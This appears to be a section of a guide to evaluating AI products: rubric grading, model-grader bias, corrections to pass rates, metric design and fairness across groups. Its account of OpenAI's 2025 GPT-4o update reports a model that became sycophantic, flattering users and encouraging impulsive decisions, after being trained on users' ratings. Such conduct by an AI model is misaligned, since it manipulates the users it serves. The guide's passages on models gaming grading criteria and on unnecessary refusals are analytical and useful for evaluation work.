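HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the best-known example of rubric grading. It consists of conversations about health, each ending with a message that the tested model has to answer. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation.

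Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, describe how the scoring works. Each criterion carries positive points for something desirable or negative points for an error or a safety risk. A model grader decides, one criterion at a time, whether the answer meets it. The score for the conversation is then:

score = points for all criteria met ÷ total positive points available

The overall result is the average across conversations, with anything below 0 counted as 0.

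Because points are added up, good content can offset a dangerous mistake. An answer that earns all 50 available points and then loses eight for a harmful error still scores 84%. *ClinConsensus*, a similar Chinese test, uses thresholds instead, so doing well on some criteria can't make up for failing others.

Rubrics also have to suit the country where the user lives. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan. One, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, concerns acute chest pain, and its rubric gives nine points for telling the person to call an emergency number. When the researchers only translated the rubric, it still required the Brazilian numbers, and none of 54 answers from 18 models earned the points. After they replaced those numbers with Japan's 119, 48 of the answers did.

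The same team found that some of the original criteria were faulty. One deducted eight points for good first-aid instructions. Another case's rubric gave seven points for stopping a medicine and also deducted ten for it.

Several tests have followed HealthBench in 2026. HealthBench Professional has 525 cases based on questions from clinicians. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for answer length because length can influence automated grading. *LiveMedBench* (2026) uses software to write the grading criteria, which is cheaper than having people write them, and compared its grader with two physicians on 50 cases.

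### Do model graders agree with doctors?

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 physicians' judgements of whether answers met particular criteria. When several physicians judged the same answer on the same criterion, they disagreed 22.5% of the time. GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original grader, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

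The usual measure of this agreement is macro F1, which applies the F1 formula to decisions instead of words. It is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so a grader can't score well by always choosing the more common verdict. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for a newer grader, Gemma-4-31B, and 0.672 for physicians on the same collection of judgements.

The nine graders that Hisada and colleagues tested did better, scoring from 0.795 to 0.851 on a similar measure, while pairs of physicians reached 0.756. The researchers compared the graders with final labels, which they had settled after reviewing every disagreement, but compared each physician with one colleague, so the higher scores don't mean that the graders were better than doctors.

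Some disagreement comes from unclear test cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. A team can fix unclear cases before looking for a better grader, although these problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

A grader that agrees fairly well with people can still be much stricter or more lenient than another. *MeditronFO* used Qwen3-30B-A3B to grade gpt-oss-120b, and the scores were higher than those OpenAI had published, by 16.3 points on the full test and 27.4 points on its hardest cases. A team that changes its grader should therefore regrade older versions of its product before comparing them with the new version.

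### Errors that no criterion covers

The rubric for the asset question catches the wrong figure because its author expected that mistake. If the product gave the right limits but added that applicants must first close their bank accounts, the answer would still score 100%, because no criterion mentions bank accounts.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens in medicine. They took answers to questions from HealthBench and two of its successors, and had a model insert one error into each answer without seeing the rubric. The 13 kinds of error included wrong doses, missed drug interactions and invented studies. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the altered HealthBench answers and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error could change a diagnosis or treatment.

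On all three tests, the original and the altered answer most often got the same score. Counting ties as half, the chance that the original would outscore the altered version was 0.599 on HealthBench and close to 0.5, the result expected from guessing, on HealthBench Professional, which averages about two criteria per question. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, even though the clinicians all agreed that these errors mattered.

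Rubrics did better when they named the exact fact that the error had changed. Adding unrelated criteria didn't help. Checking each factual claim separately is a possible remedy. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 pairs of answers that the rubrics had scored equally, using a checker that searched for evidence on each claim. It caught about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody has established how many of those flags were false alarms. Checking a benefits chatbot is easier because its claims should all come from a limited set of official pages, so a grader could compare each claim with those pages instead of searching more widely.

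### When the verified answer contradicts the grader

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Against the Reference* that model graders often rely on their own knowledge even when they are shown the verified answer. They took questions from four public sets and replaced the verified answers with wrong ones. For a question about the best goalkeeper, one version replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Jens Lehmann, a plausible alternative, and another used someone who had nothing to do with football.

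The researchers then paired each supplied answer with one candidate answer that matched it and one that didn't. The 13 graders had to mark a candidate as correct only if it matched the supplied answer, so guessing would score 50%. These are the results for four of the graders on a set of science questions, using random replacements.

| Grader | Accuracy with the real answer | Accuracy with a replaced answer |
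|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The graders' accuracy fell most when the candidate matched the replacement answer. They rejected the candidate anyway, because it conflicted with what they had learned in training. When the replacement was an answer the grader itself would have given, the drop almost disappeared.

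GPT-5 lost at most three points on each of the four sets, so a strong recent grader may be fairly safe. But teams often choose smaller models to save money, and prompting did not solve the problem for GPT-4o. On the science questions, more direct instructions reduced its loss from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They had 11 graders choose the better of two answers and measured how often the graders' choices matched people's. GPT-4o, which was stronger than any of the graders, wrote a reference answer for each task. With a reference and detailed instructions on how to use it, the graders matched people's choices 79.1% of the time on average, compared with 72.3% for a standard prompt with no reference.

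Better instructions account for some of that gain. The researchers' own prompt scored 73.7% without a reference, so the reference and the guidance on using it added about five points. When they included a reference in two older prompts that gave little guidance on using it, accuracy reached only 74.0% and 74.8%.

The two studies are compatible because their graders received very different answers. Shi's team gave weaker graders good answers from a stronger model, which could fill gaps in their knowledge. Lee and Hwang's team deliberately supplied false answers that contradicted the graders' own knowledge. Even in that study, most graders scored well above 90% when they had the correct answers.

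The risk for a product team is greatest when the verified answer is correct but unfamiliar to the grader. A grader may have learned that most states ignore the SNAP asset limit, and therefore reject a correct answer for a state that applies it. Frequently changing facts seem to be less of a problem. Graders accepted replacements for these facts more often, perhaps because they had learned the originals less firmly.

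A team can run a small version of this experiment on its own grader by taking 20 verified answers that are new or local, writing one matching answer and one outdated answer for each, and checking whether it grades all 40 correctly. It may also help to ask the grader about one fact at a time, such as "Does the answer give $4,750 as the higher limit?" Farrow and colleagues found that specific criteria made the results depend less on the choice of grader.

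### Measuring and correcting a grader's mistakes

People check a model grader by marking a sample of the product's answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians who had not helped write the criteria independently judged 159 answers, and the majority view became the label. Comparing a grader's verdicts with the human labels gives its sensitivity, the share of right answers that it passes, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers that it fails.

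Model graders and people can disagree about whether an answer is correct. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model grader agreed with people on 88.3% of answers to legal questions. It marked 97% of the wrong answers as wrong but only 85% of the right answers as right, sometimes because a right answer left out detail. As a result, it put the share of correct answers at 62.1%, while people put it at 72.0%. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language test, found that one of its graders usually erred by being too strict and the other by being too lenient.

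A team that knows both numbers can correct the pass rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader passes 98% of right answers and fails 70% of wrong ones, and it passes 90% of the product's answers overall. The share of answers that are actually right is (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.98 + 0.70 − 1), which is 0.60 ÷ 0.68, or about 88%. Of 1,000 answers, then, about 882 are right and 118 are wrong. The grader passes about 864 of the right answers and 35 of the wrong ones, for a total of 899, which matches the 90% pass rate after rounding.

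The size of the error depends on how good the product is.

| True rate | What this grader reports |
|---|---|
| 60% | 70.8% |
| 75% | 81.0% |
| 88% | 89.8% |
| 97% | 96.0% |

A weak product looks better than it is because the grader passes many of its wrong answers. A very good product looks slightly worse than it is because it has few wrong answers to pass, and the grader rejects some right ones. The grader also makes improvements look smaller, so a rise from 60% to 75% appears to be about ten points.

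The human sample has to contain enough wrong answers. If the product is right 88% of the time, 200 random answers include only about 24 wrong ones. By chance, the grader might mark 14 or 19 of these as wrong instead of the expected 17, and the corrected rate would then be 86% or 90%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample before deciding how to divide the remaining labels. With their method, about 60 of the 200 labels would go to wrong answers for this grader.

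Wrong answers for testing the grader are hard to collect without distorting the result. If the team selects only answers that the grader has failed, it will miss the wrong answers that the grader passed, and the grader's specificity will look perfect. One source of wrong answers is an earlier, weaker version of the product, provided that its mistakes resemble those of the current version.

### When the correction breaks down

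The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. If J is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate changes the corrected rate by ten points.

Correction can also fail when the grader's error rates differ between the versions a team is comparing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example with biology questions, where Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. A grader's uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 against 0.38 for Qwen's.

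The same thing can happen with groups of users. Suppose the benefits chatbot is right 88% of the time in both English and Welsh, and the grader described above passes only 90% of right answers in Welsh but is otherwise unchanged. It would score the chatbot at 90% in English and 83% in Welsh. If the team corrects both scores with the English error rates, English falls to 88% and Welsh to 78%, which widens the false gap from 7 points to 10.

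A lenient grader can hide a real gap in accuracy between languages. If only 75% of the Welsh answers are right but the grader fails just 40% of the wrong ones, the measured accuracy is 88.5%. The English correction lowers this to 86%, which looks nearly as good as the English result.

There is some evidence that graders vary in this way. *JuICE* (2026) cites earlier research in which graders tended to give middling scores in languages with little training data. Jadhav (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, had two models mark student work and changed only the writing style. Both marked essays differently when the language was informal, ungrammatical or typical of a non-native speaker, even when instructed not to. Jadhav studied students' writing, but the same bias could affect how a chatbot's answers are graded if it adapts its style to the user.

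The remedy is to estimate the error rates separately for each version and each important group, which requires more human labels. Fiedler got the steadiest results from another method, PPI++, which starts from the human marks:

estimate = human pass rate in the sample + weight × (grader's pass rate on all answers − grader's pass rate in the sample)

Suppose people pass 87% of a random sample, and the grader passes 89% of the same sample and 90% of all the answers. With a weight of 0.8, the estimate is 87.8%. The method chooses a smaller weight for a worse grader, so with a useless grader the estimate is the human result. In the biology example, the method correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, at about 15 points instead of five.

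### Graders that favour their own family

Model graders tend to prefer their own answers and those of closely related models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using criteria that a program could check, such as whether an answer followed a formatting instruction. When an answer failed a criterion, some graders were more than 50% more likely to wrongly mark the criterion as met if the answer was their own. On HealthBench, where the criteria need more judgement, this bias changed models' scores by up to ten points.

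*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer removed only about 8% of the graders' bias. The graders seem to give higher scores to answers that resemble their own, whether or not the model is named.

A grader's bias towards models from its own family matters most when a team is choosing between models. Suppose the grader described earlier comes from the same family as one candidate and passes 45% of that candidate's wrong answers instead of 30%. This gives the candidate a six-point advantage if both candidates are right 60% of the time, but less than two points if both are right 88% of the time, because there are fewer wrong answers to pass.

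Using a grader from a different model family than any of the candidates is safer. Combining several graders also reduces the bias, but Pombal and colleagues found that some remained. A second grader can at least show whether a result depends on the first. In *EvalSense*, for example, the best grader was a Gemma model, and it ranked the two Gemma candidates highest. Graders built on Llama mostly ranked them highest too, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation.

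### What people still need to read

The correction formula estimates how many answers are wrong, but it doesn't identify them. In the example with 1,000 answers, the 35 wrong answers that the grader passed are still among the 899 passes. If one of them tells a disabled applicant not to apply, only someone who reads it will notice. That is another reason to read a sample of the passes, particularly on questions where a mistake could cost someone money or harm their health.

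Human marks are also more useful for measuring accuracy than one might expect from so few. Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculated that a corrected grader can give a less precise estimate than people who simply mark the same number of answers. They examined seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between pairs of answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human marking alone. The grader with 98% sensitivity and 70% specificity would beat it, but would reduce the margin of error by less than a tenth, even with unlimited answers to grade.

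A team that needs one accuracy figure for a release decision may do nearly as well by having experts mark a few hundred random answers as by using a model grader. A model grader is more useful during development, when the team reruns its cases after every change. The team should have experts mark a new sample whenever it changes the grader or the underlying model, or opens the product to a new group of users, because any of these can change the grader's error rates.

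## Which metrics show whether users get what they came for?

Even if a team grades every answer correctly, the accuracy score may not show whether users get what they came for. The benefits chatbot might score 95% while claimants misread its answers, give up when it declines to answer, or leave out a fact about their household that changes which rule applies.

### From an objective to a number

To choose a metric, a team first decides what users are trying to achieve and which quality of the product helps them achieve it. It then decides how to express that quality as a number and what number is good enough. Any of these decisions can be wrong even if the others are right.

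| Decision | In the benefits chatbot | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Claimants find out what they can claim | The department aims for fewer phone calls, which would also fall if people gave up |
| Quality | Answers are correct and people can act on them | The team checks only whether answers are correct |
| Metric | Share of answers with every required fact and no false ones | The grader accepts an answer that buries the key fact in the tenth paragraph |
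| Threshold | 95% | The team copies the figure from a product whose mistakes do less harm |

A standard measure of completeness can fail on medical summaries, according to the AI Verify Foundation, because it may give equal weight to every key claim in the source. Suppose a colonoscopy report contains 20 key claims and the summary omits only the number of polyps. The summary scores 95%, but a doctor who needs the polyp count can't rely on it. The foundation advises teams to have a subject expert approve both a metric's definition and the way the software calculates it.

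### Refusals at an airport and emails at a bank

Two products in the Singapore pilot show how much depends on a metric's exact definition. Changi Airport Group's chatbot, AskMax, answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. The company worried that AskMax might refuse questions it had the information to answer. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), a testing firm simulated about 100 conversations on each topic, used a classifier to flag unnecessary refusals, and had people check a sample.

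The pilot's metric for this risk was the share of refused requests that were within the chatbot's remit and covered by its documents. This helps a team judge whether its filters are refusing the right things, but it can mislead when comparing versions. Suppose two versions each receive 1,000 requests, of which 850 are answerable. One refuses 10 requests, five of them wrongly, and scores 50%. The other refuses 200, 60 of them wrongly, and scores 30%, which looks better even though it wrongly refused twelve times as many requests. Dividing the wrong refusals by the 850 answerable requests gives 0.6% for the first version and 7.1% for the second.

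Neither version of the metric counts travellers whose questions the documents don't cover. The chatbot is right to decline to answer, but these travellers still leave without an answer, so the airport would need to count their questions separately.

A second firm sent Changi's AskMax about 27,000 hostile prompts and measured how many steps it took to draw out unwanted content. No accepted standard exists for how many steps are enough, so Changi had to interpret the results against its own expectations.

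Standard Chartered, a bank, tested a tool that drafts emails for staff who look after wealthy clients. The AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025) lists two metrics for accuracy, a hallucination rate and a contradiction rate. A model grader compared each draft with the data the tool had received, which included the client's profile and the bank's view of the markets. A draft contains a hallucination if it mentions a client's recent retirement that isn't in the data, and a contradiction if it calls a client cautious when the profile records a high appetite for risk. Experts graded some of the drafts on the same metrics to check the model grader.

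Both rates measure whether the tool used its inputs faithfully, which is reasonable for testing the tool. An email can still be wrong when both rates are zero, because the client's profile may be out of date.

The bank's measure of engagement was further from its purpose. The bank wanted engaging emails because dull ones might reduce response rates and client satisfaction. The testers took the engagement requirements from the tool's instructions and calculated the percentage that each draft met. This percentage shows how closely the drafts followed the instructions. The bank could find out whether clients reply more often only by sending emails and counting the replies.

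### When is it better to decline?

A product that declines difficult questions makes fewer mistakes but helps fewer people. Suppose the department is choosing between two versions of its chatbot. Product A answers everything and is right 90% of the time. Product B declines 15% of questions and is right on 95% of the rest. For every 100 questions, the results are:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
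| Product A | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Product B | 80.75 | 4.25 | 15 |

A larger share of B's answers are right, but A answers a larger share of all questions correctly. Both metrics are commonly called "accuracy".

To choose between the products, the department has to decide how bad a wrong answer is. Let a right answer be worth 1 point, a declined question 0, and a wrong answer −c. A then scores 90 − 10c and B scores 80.75 − 4.25c. B is better when:

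5.75c > 9.25, or c > 1.6 approximately

B gives 9.25 fewer right answers but also 5.75 fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right one does good.

| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 76.5 |
| 2 | 70 | 72.25 |
| 5 | 40 | 59.5 |

Declining usually has a downside, though. If it sends claimants to a phone queue and does half as much harm as a right answer does good, B is better only when c is above 2.9. If B passes the question to an adviser, and the delayed answer is worth half as much as an immediate one, B is better when c is above 0.3. Improving what happens after a refusal can therefore matter as much as improving the model.

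By the same reasoning, if declining is worth 0, the product should answer an individual question when its chance of being right is above c ÷ (1 + c). This threshold is 62% if c is 1.6, 83% if c is 5 and 95% if c is 19. The rule works only if the product can estimate its own chance of being right. The team can test this by checking whether answers with an estimated 80% chance are right about 80% of the time.

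OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on safety tests of the GPT-5 models, contains a more extreme comparison. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly without web access. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer about half. The older model ranks first by correct answers, but by the calculation above, the newer one is better if a wrong answer does more than 4% as much harm as a right answer does good.

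### Who should set the cost?

The developers can calculate the break-even point, but they shouldn't choose c. They don't answer to a claimant who loses money, and they may be tempted to pick a value that favours the version they have just built. In the benefits example, the official responsible for the service should choose it. Benefits advisers can tell that official what usually happens after a wrong answer, and people who have claimed benefits can describe what it is like to be turned away.

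It helps to ask these people, before they see the scores, how many right answers they would give up to avoid one wrong one. They don't need to agree on an exact number. If their answers range from three to ten, B is better throughout that range, assuming that declining to answer does no harm. If they range from one to three, the department needs to discuss further how much harm a wrong answer does, or look for a better product.

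A single penalty for wrong answers won't suit every question. Giving the wrong opening hours for an office wastes a morning, while wrongly telling a disabled person not to apply could cost them months of payments. The department can set a separate penalty for each type of question. It may then accept Product A's behaviour on opening hours but require Product B's on eligibility.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

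In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an unusually full account of its testing in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reward signals are the scores that training uses to make some kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

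OpenAI then put the model through its usual checks:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed inputs | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on trials by internal experts | How the model felt in use | Some testers uneasy |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
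| A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares them with the rest | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI also red-teamed its most advanced models and risky new features, and tested them for severe dangers such as help with biological weapons.

None of the tests that OpenAI used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers did not name sycophancy either. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

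OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a vague warning. It launched the update because users in the A/B test responded positively, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

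The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had helped cause the fault. Training had pushed the model towards answers that people rate highly, so high ratings were weak evidence that the answers were good for users. A measure not used in training, such as how often the model endorsed a bad plan, would have been a better test.

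The case is less clear evidence for trusting experts' instincts. OpenAI gave no figures for how many testers were uneasy or how strongly users preferred the update. People also remember this warning because it proved right. Without a record of the launches that felt slightly off to testers but turned out well, nobody can tell how often such warnings are false alarms. A sensible response to a vague warning is to delay the launch long enough to find out what the testers are noticing and write test cases for it.

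OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on trials more weight, improve its offline and A/B tests, and let some volunteers try certain models early. It said it would explain the known limitations of its updates.

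### What OpenAI has done about sycophancy since

The *GPT-5 System Card* followed in August 2025 and included scores for sycophancy. OpenAI tested models on fixed conversations that resembled real use and could provoke a sycophantic answer. On a scale where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the GPT-5 reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, the main GPT-5 model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o among free users and 75% less often among paying users.

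This partly fulfils the promise, since OpenAI published the scores but did not say what score would have stopped the launch. It had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, which creates a milder form of the problem with thumbs-up ratings. If the training score and the test both miss some kinds of sycophancy, the model can improve on both while remaining sycophantic in those ways. The A/B figures are more reassuring because they come from real conversations, though OpenAI called them preliminary.

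In October 2025, OpenAI added new sets of test conversations on emotionally sensitive topics after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes simulated users who hold long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. The simulated users respond to what the model writes, and graders check every message from the model instead of only the last, which helps catch problems that build up over a conversation. Astra did better than its predecessor on all three topics.

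OpenAI intended to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, but many users objected, and it remained available until February 2026. When OpenAI removed it, it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026). Users' attachment to it is another reason to be careful about treating popularity as a measure of quality.

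### Good answers, poor decisions

A correct answer helps only if the person understands it and acts on it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 UK participants medical scenarios from a set of ten that doctors wrote. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

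The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

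People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either task. Some left out important symptoms, and others did not choose a relevant condition that the chatbot had mentioned among several. Small differences in wording also affected the chatbot's advice. When two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, it told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

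The team then replaced the human participants with models playing patients. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results predicted poorly where people would struggle. This matters for product teams because simulated scenarios were the most common source of inputs in the Singapore pilot's chart. Such scenarios are useful for finding faults in a product's answers, but they can miss problems in how people use those answers.

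The participants were acting out scenarios, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026, so the percentages are out of date. A stronger model that asks better follow-up questions might close much of the gap, but a team would need to test that with people.

Users can also misjudge whether a product has helped them. The evaluation group METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 in which 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on some and forbidden on others. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial no longer shows how they affect speed. It still shows why a team should measure how long tasks take as well as ask users whether the product saves them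 time.

### Would a maintainer accept the work?

Programming lets testers compare an easily computed metric with what users need. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified use automated tests to judge changes to a program, but in practice a change is useful only if a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the program, agrees to merge it into the main version.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared passing a benchmark's automated tests with being accepted by a project's maintainers. Four maintainers of three open-source programs reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without being told who or what had written them. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR allowed for their strictness by dividing every acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose changes were accepted 34%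 of the time would therefore score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when automated tests did. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others failed to fix the original problem or broke other parts of the program.

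The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually revise the work after the maintainer's comments. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tries to judge code changes by the maintainer's standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method used in the first version, released in June. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on 36 open-source projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the maintainer listed the criteria for a good change and marked some as blockers, which a change must meet to be merged. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

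This rule prevents good style from making up for a serious fault, as points earned elsewhere can on HealthBench. The graders check whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, whether it touches only the necessary files, and whether the code follows the project's conventions. If the AI system has written tests, the graders also run them on the original, faulty program. The tests should fail, because a test that passes before the repair can't show that the repair worked.

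One task was to write a single function to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning, then printed the remaining lines directly to the same place. Users would see the same text. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this problem a blocker, so the change failed.

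Each maintainer tested the criteria by trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then by writing a valid solution that differed from the expected one to see whether the graders would wrongly reject it. The maintainer also wrote four solutions of different quality to check that the scores separated them. These are good precautions for any rubric. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than on SWE-Bench Pro, but in one place they say the figure covers only bad solutions that passed, and in another they say it covers all errors.

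Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version that also combines hidden tests with maintainers' criteria and reports results on two nested sets of tasks.

FrontierCode is closer to real use than automated tests alone, but it still only approximates a maintainer's decision. Maintainers write the criteria in advance and software applies them, so a fault that nobody anticipated can get through. METR found that maintainers rejected nearly a third of human work that had previously been merged, which suggests that another maintainer might have listed different blockers.

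### When a cheap metric is good enough

A team can't run a randomised trial every time it changes a sentence in its chatbot's instructions. Simpler metrics give results within minutes and can detect small changes that differences between users would hide in a trial. Measuring components separately also helps to locate faults.

The alternatives take a lot of work. Writing the first FrontierCode tasks took more than 6,000 hours. At Standard Chartered, the two teams expected to spend about 620 hours on testing, with the testers doing most of it, while using the models cost only a few hundred dollars. Much of the human work went into designing the tests, so repeating them after a change should take far less work.

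Automated metrics can be more reliable for rejecting bad work than for approving good work. METR had maintainers review a small number of AI-written changes, covering 27 problems, that had failed automated tests. It found that the tests had rejected a valid solution for only one problem. A developer could therefore use such tests to discard most bad changes quickly and have a maintainer review the rest. METR also acknowledges that benchmarks are useful for comparing models, even though their scores overstate how much of the work people would accept.

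A metric that is easy to run can also change by about as much as a more realistic one. OpenAI's sycophancy score on fixed conversations fell by 64% from GPT-4o to the main GPT-5 model, and sycophancy in real conversations fell by a similar 69% and 75%. One comparison can't establish that the fixed test will always predict real use, but comparisons like this are the right kind of evidence to collect.

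The danger grows when a team uses a metric as a target, because developers then keep any change that raises the score, even if it does nothing for users. For example, longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria in a rubric. On HealthBench, GPT-5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 58.4 to 56.9, but after OpenAI adjusted the scores for length, Astra led by 58.3 to 56.5.

The department can check its metric with a small study before launch. It could give people realistic descriptions of a household, let some use the chatbot and others the existing web pages, and ask them all which benefits they would apply for and what evidence they would send. Benefits advisers would mark those decisions instead of the chatbot's answers. If the version with the higher accuracy score also leads to better decisions, the team can use that score to judge routine changes. It can repeat the study when it changes how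 the chatbot asks questions or presents its answers.

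## How can tests cover demographic groups, and what counts as fair performance?

An average over all users can hide a group that the product serves badly. Suppose the benefits chatbot has a release threshold of 95%, and the department tests it on 1,000 questions.

| Language | Questions | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| Welsh | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 952 | 95.2% |

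The chatbot passes, although 30% of its Welsh answers are wrong. A team judged on the average also has little reason to work on Welsh, because correcting the last 18 English answers would raise the average by 1.8 points, as much as lifting Welsh from 70% to 88%.

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made this kind of failure widely known. They tested three commercial systems that classified faces in photographs as male or female. The systems misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021), Barocas and colleagues argued that when testers report results by group, their choice of groups, data and metrics affects what they can find, so they should make those choices deliberately and explain them.

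### Choosing the groups

A product can be unfair to the person using it or to someone it writes about. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by OpenAI, calls fairness to the user "first-person fairness" and contrasts it with fairness to third parties, such as the job applicants that a screening tool ranks. Most earlier research dealt with third parties, although more people may use a chatbot to write their own CV than to screen other people's.

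A team can choose its groups by working through a few questions.

| Question | Possible answers for the benefits chatbot |
|---|---|
| Who will use it? | Claimants, unpaid carers, older people with little experience of chatbots |
| Whom will it write about? | Claimants' partners, children and lodgers |
| Which languages and dialects? | Welsh, regional English, English as a second language |
| Which disabilities? | Blindness (with a screen reader), dyslexia, speech impairments (with voice input) |
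| Which combinations? | Disabled people who write in Welsh |

Combinations of groups need separate results because a chatbot can do well for each group overall but badly for people who belong to both. It could be right 92% of the time for Welsh speakers and 92% of the time for disabled people, but only 70% of the time for disabled Welsh speakers. But a team can't test every combination. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, three age bands and disabled or not make 60 combinations, which leaves five cases for each in a set of 300. Testing a few combinations that advisers have reason to worry about is more practical.

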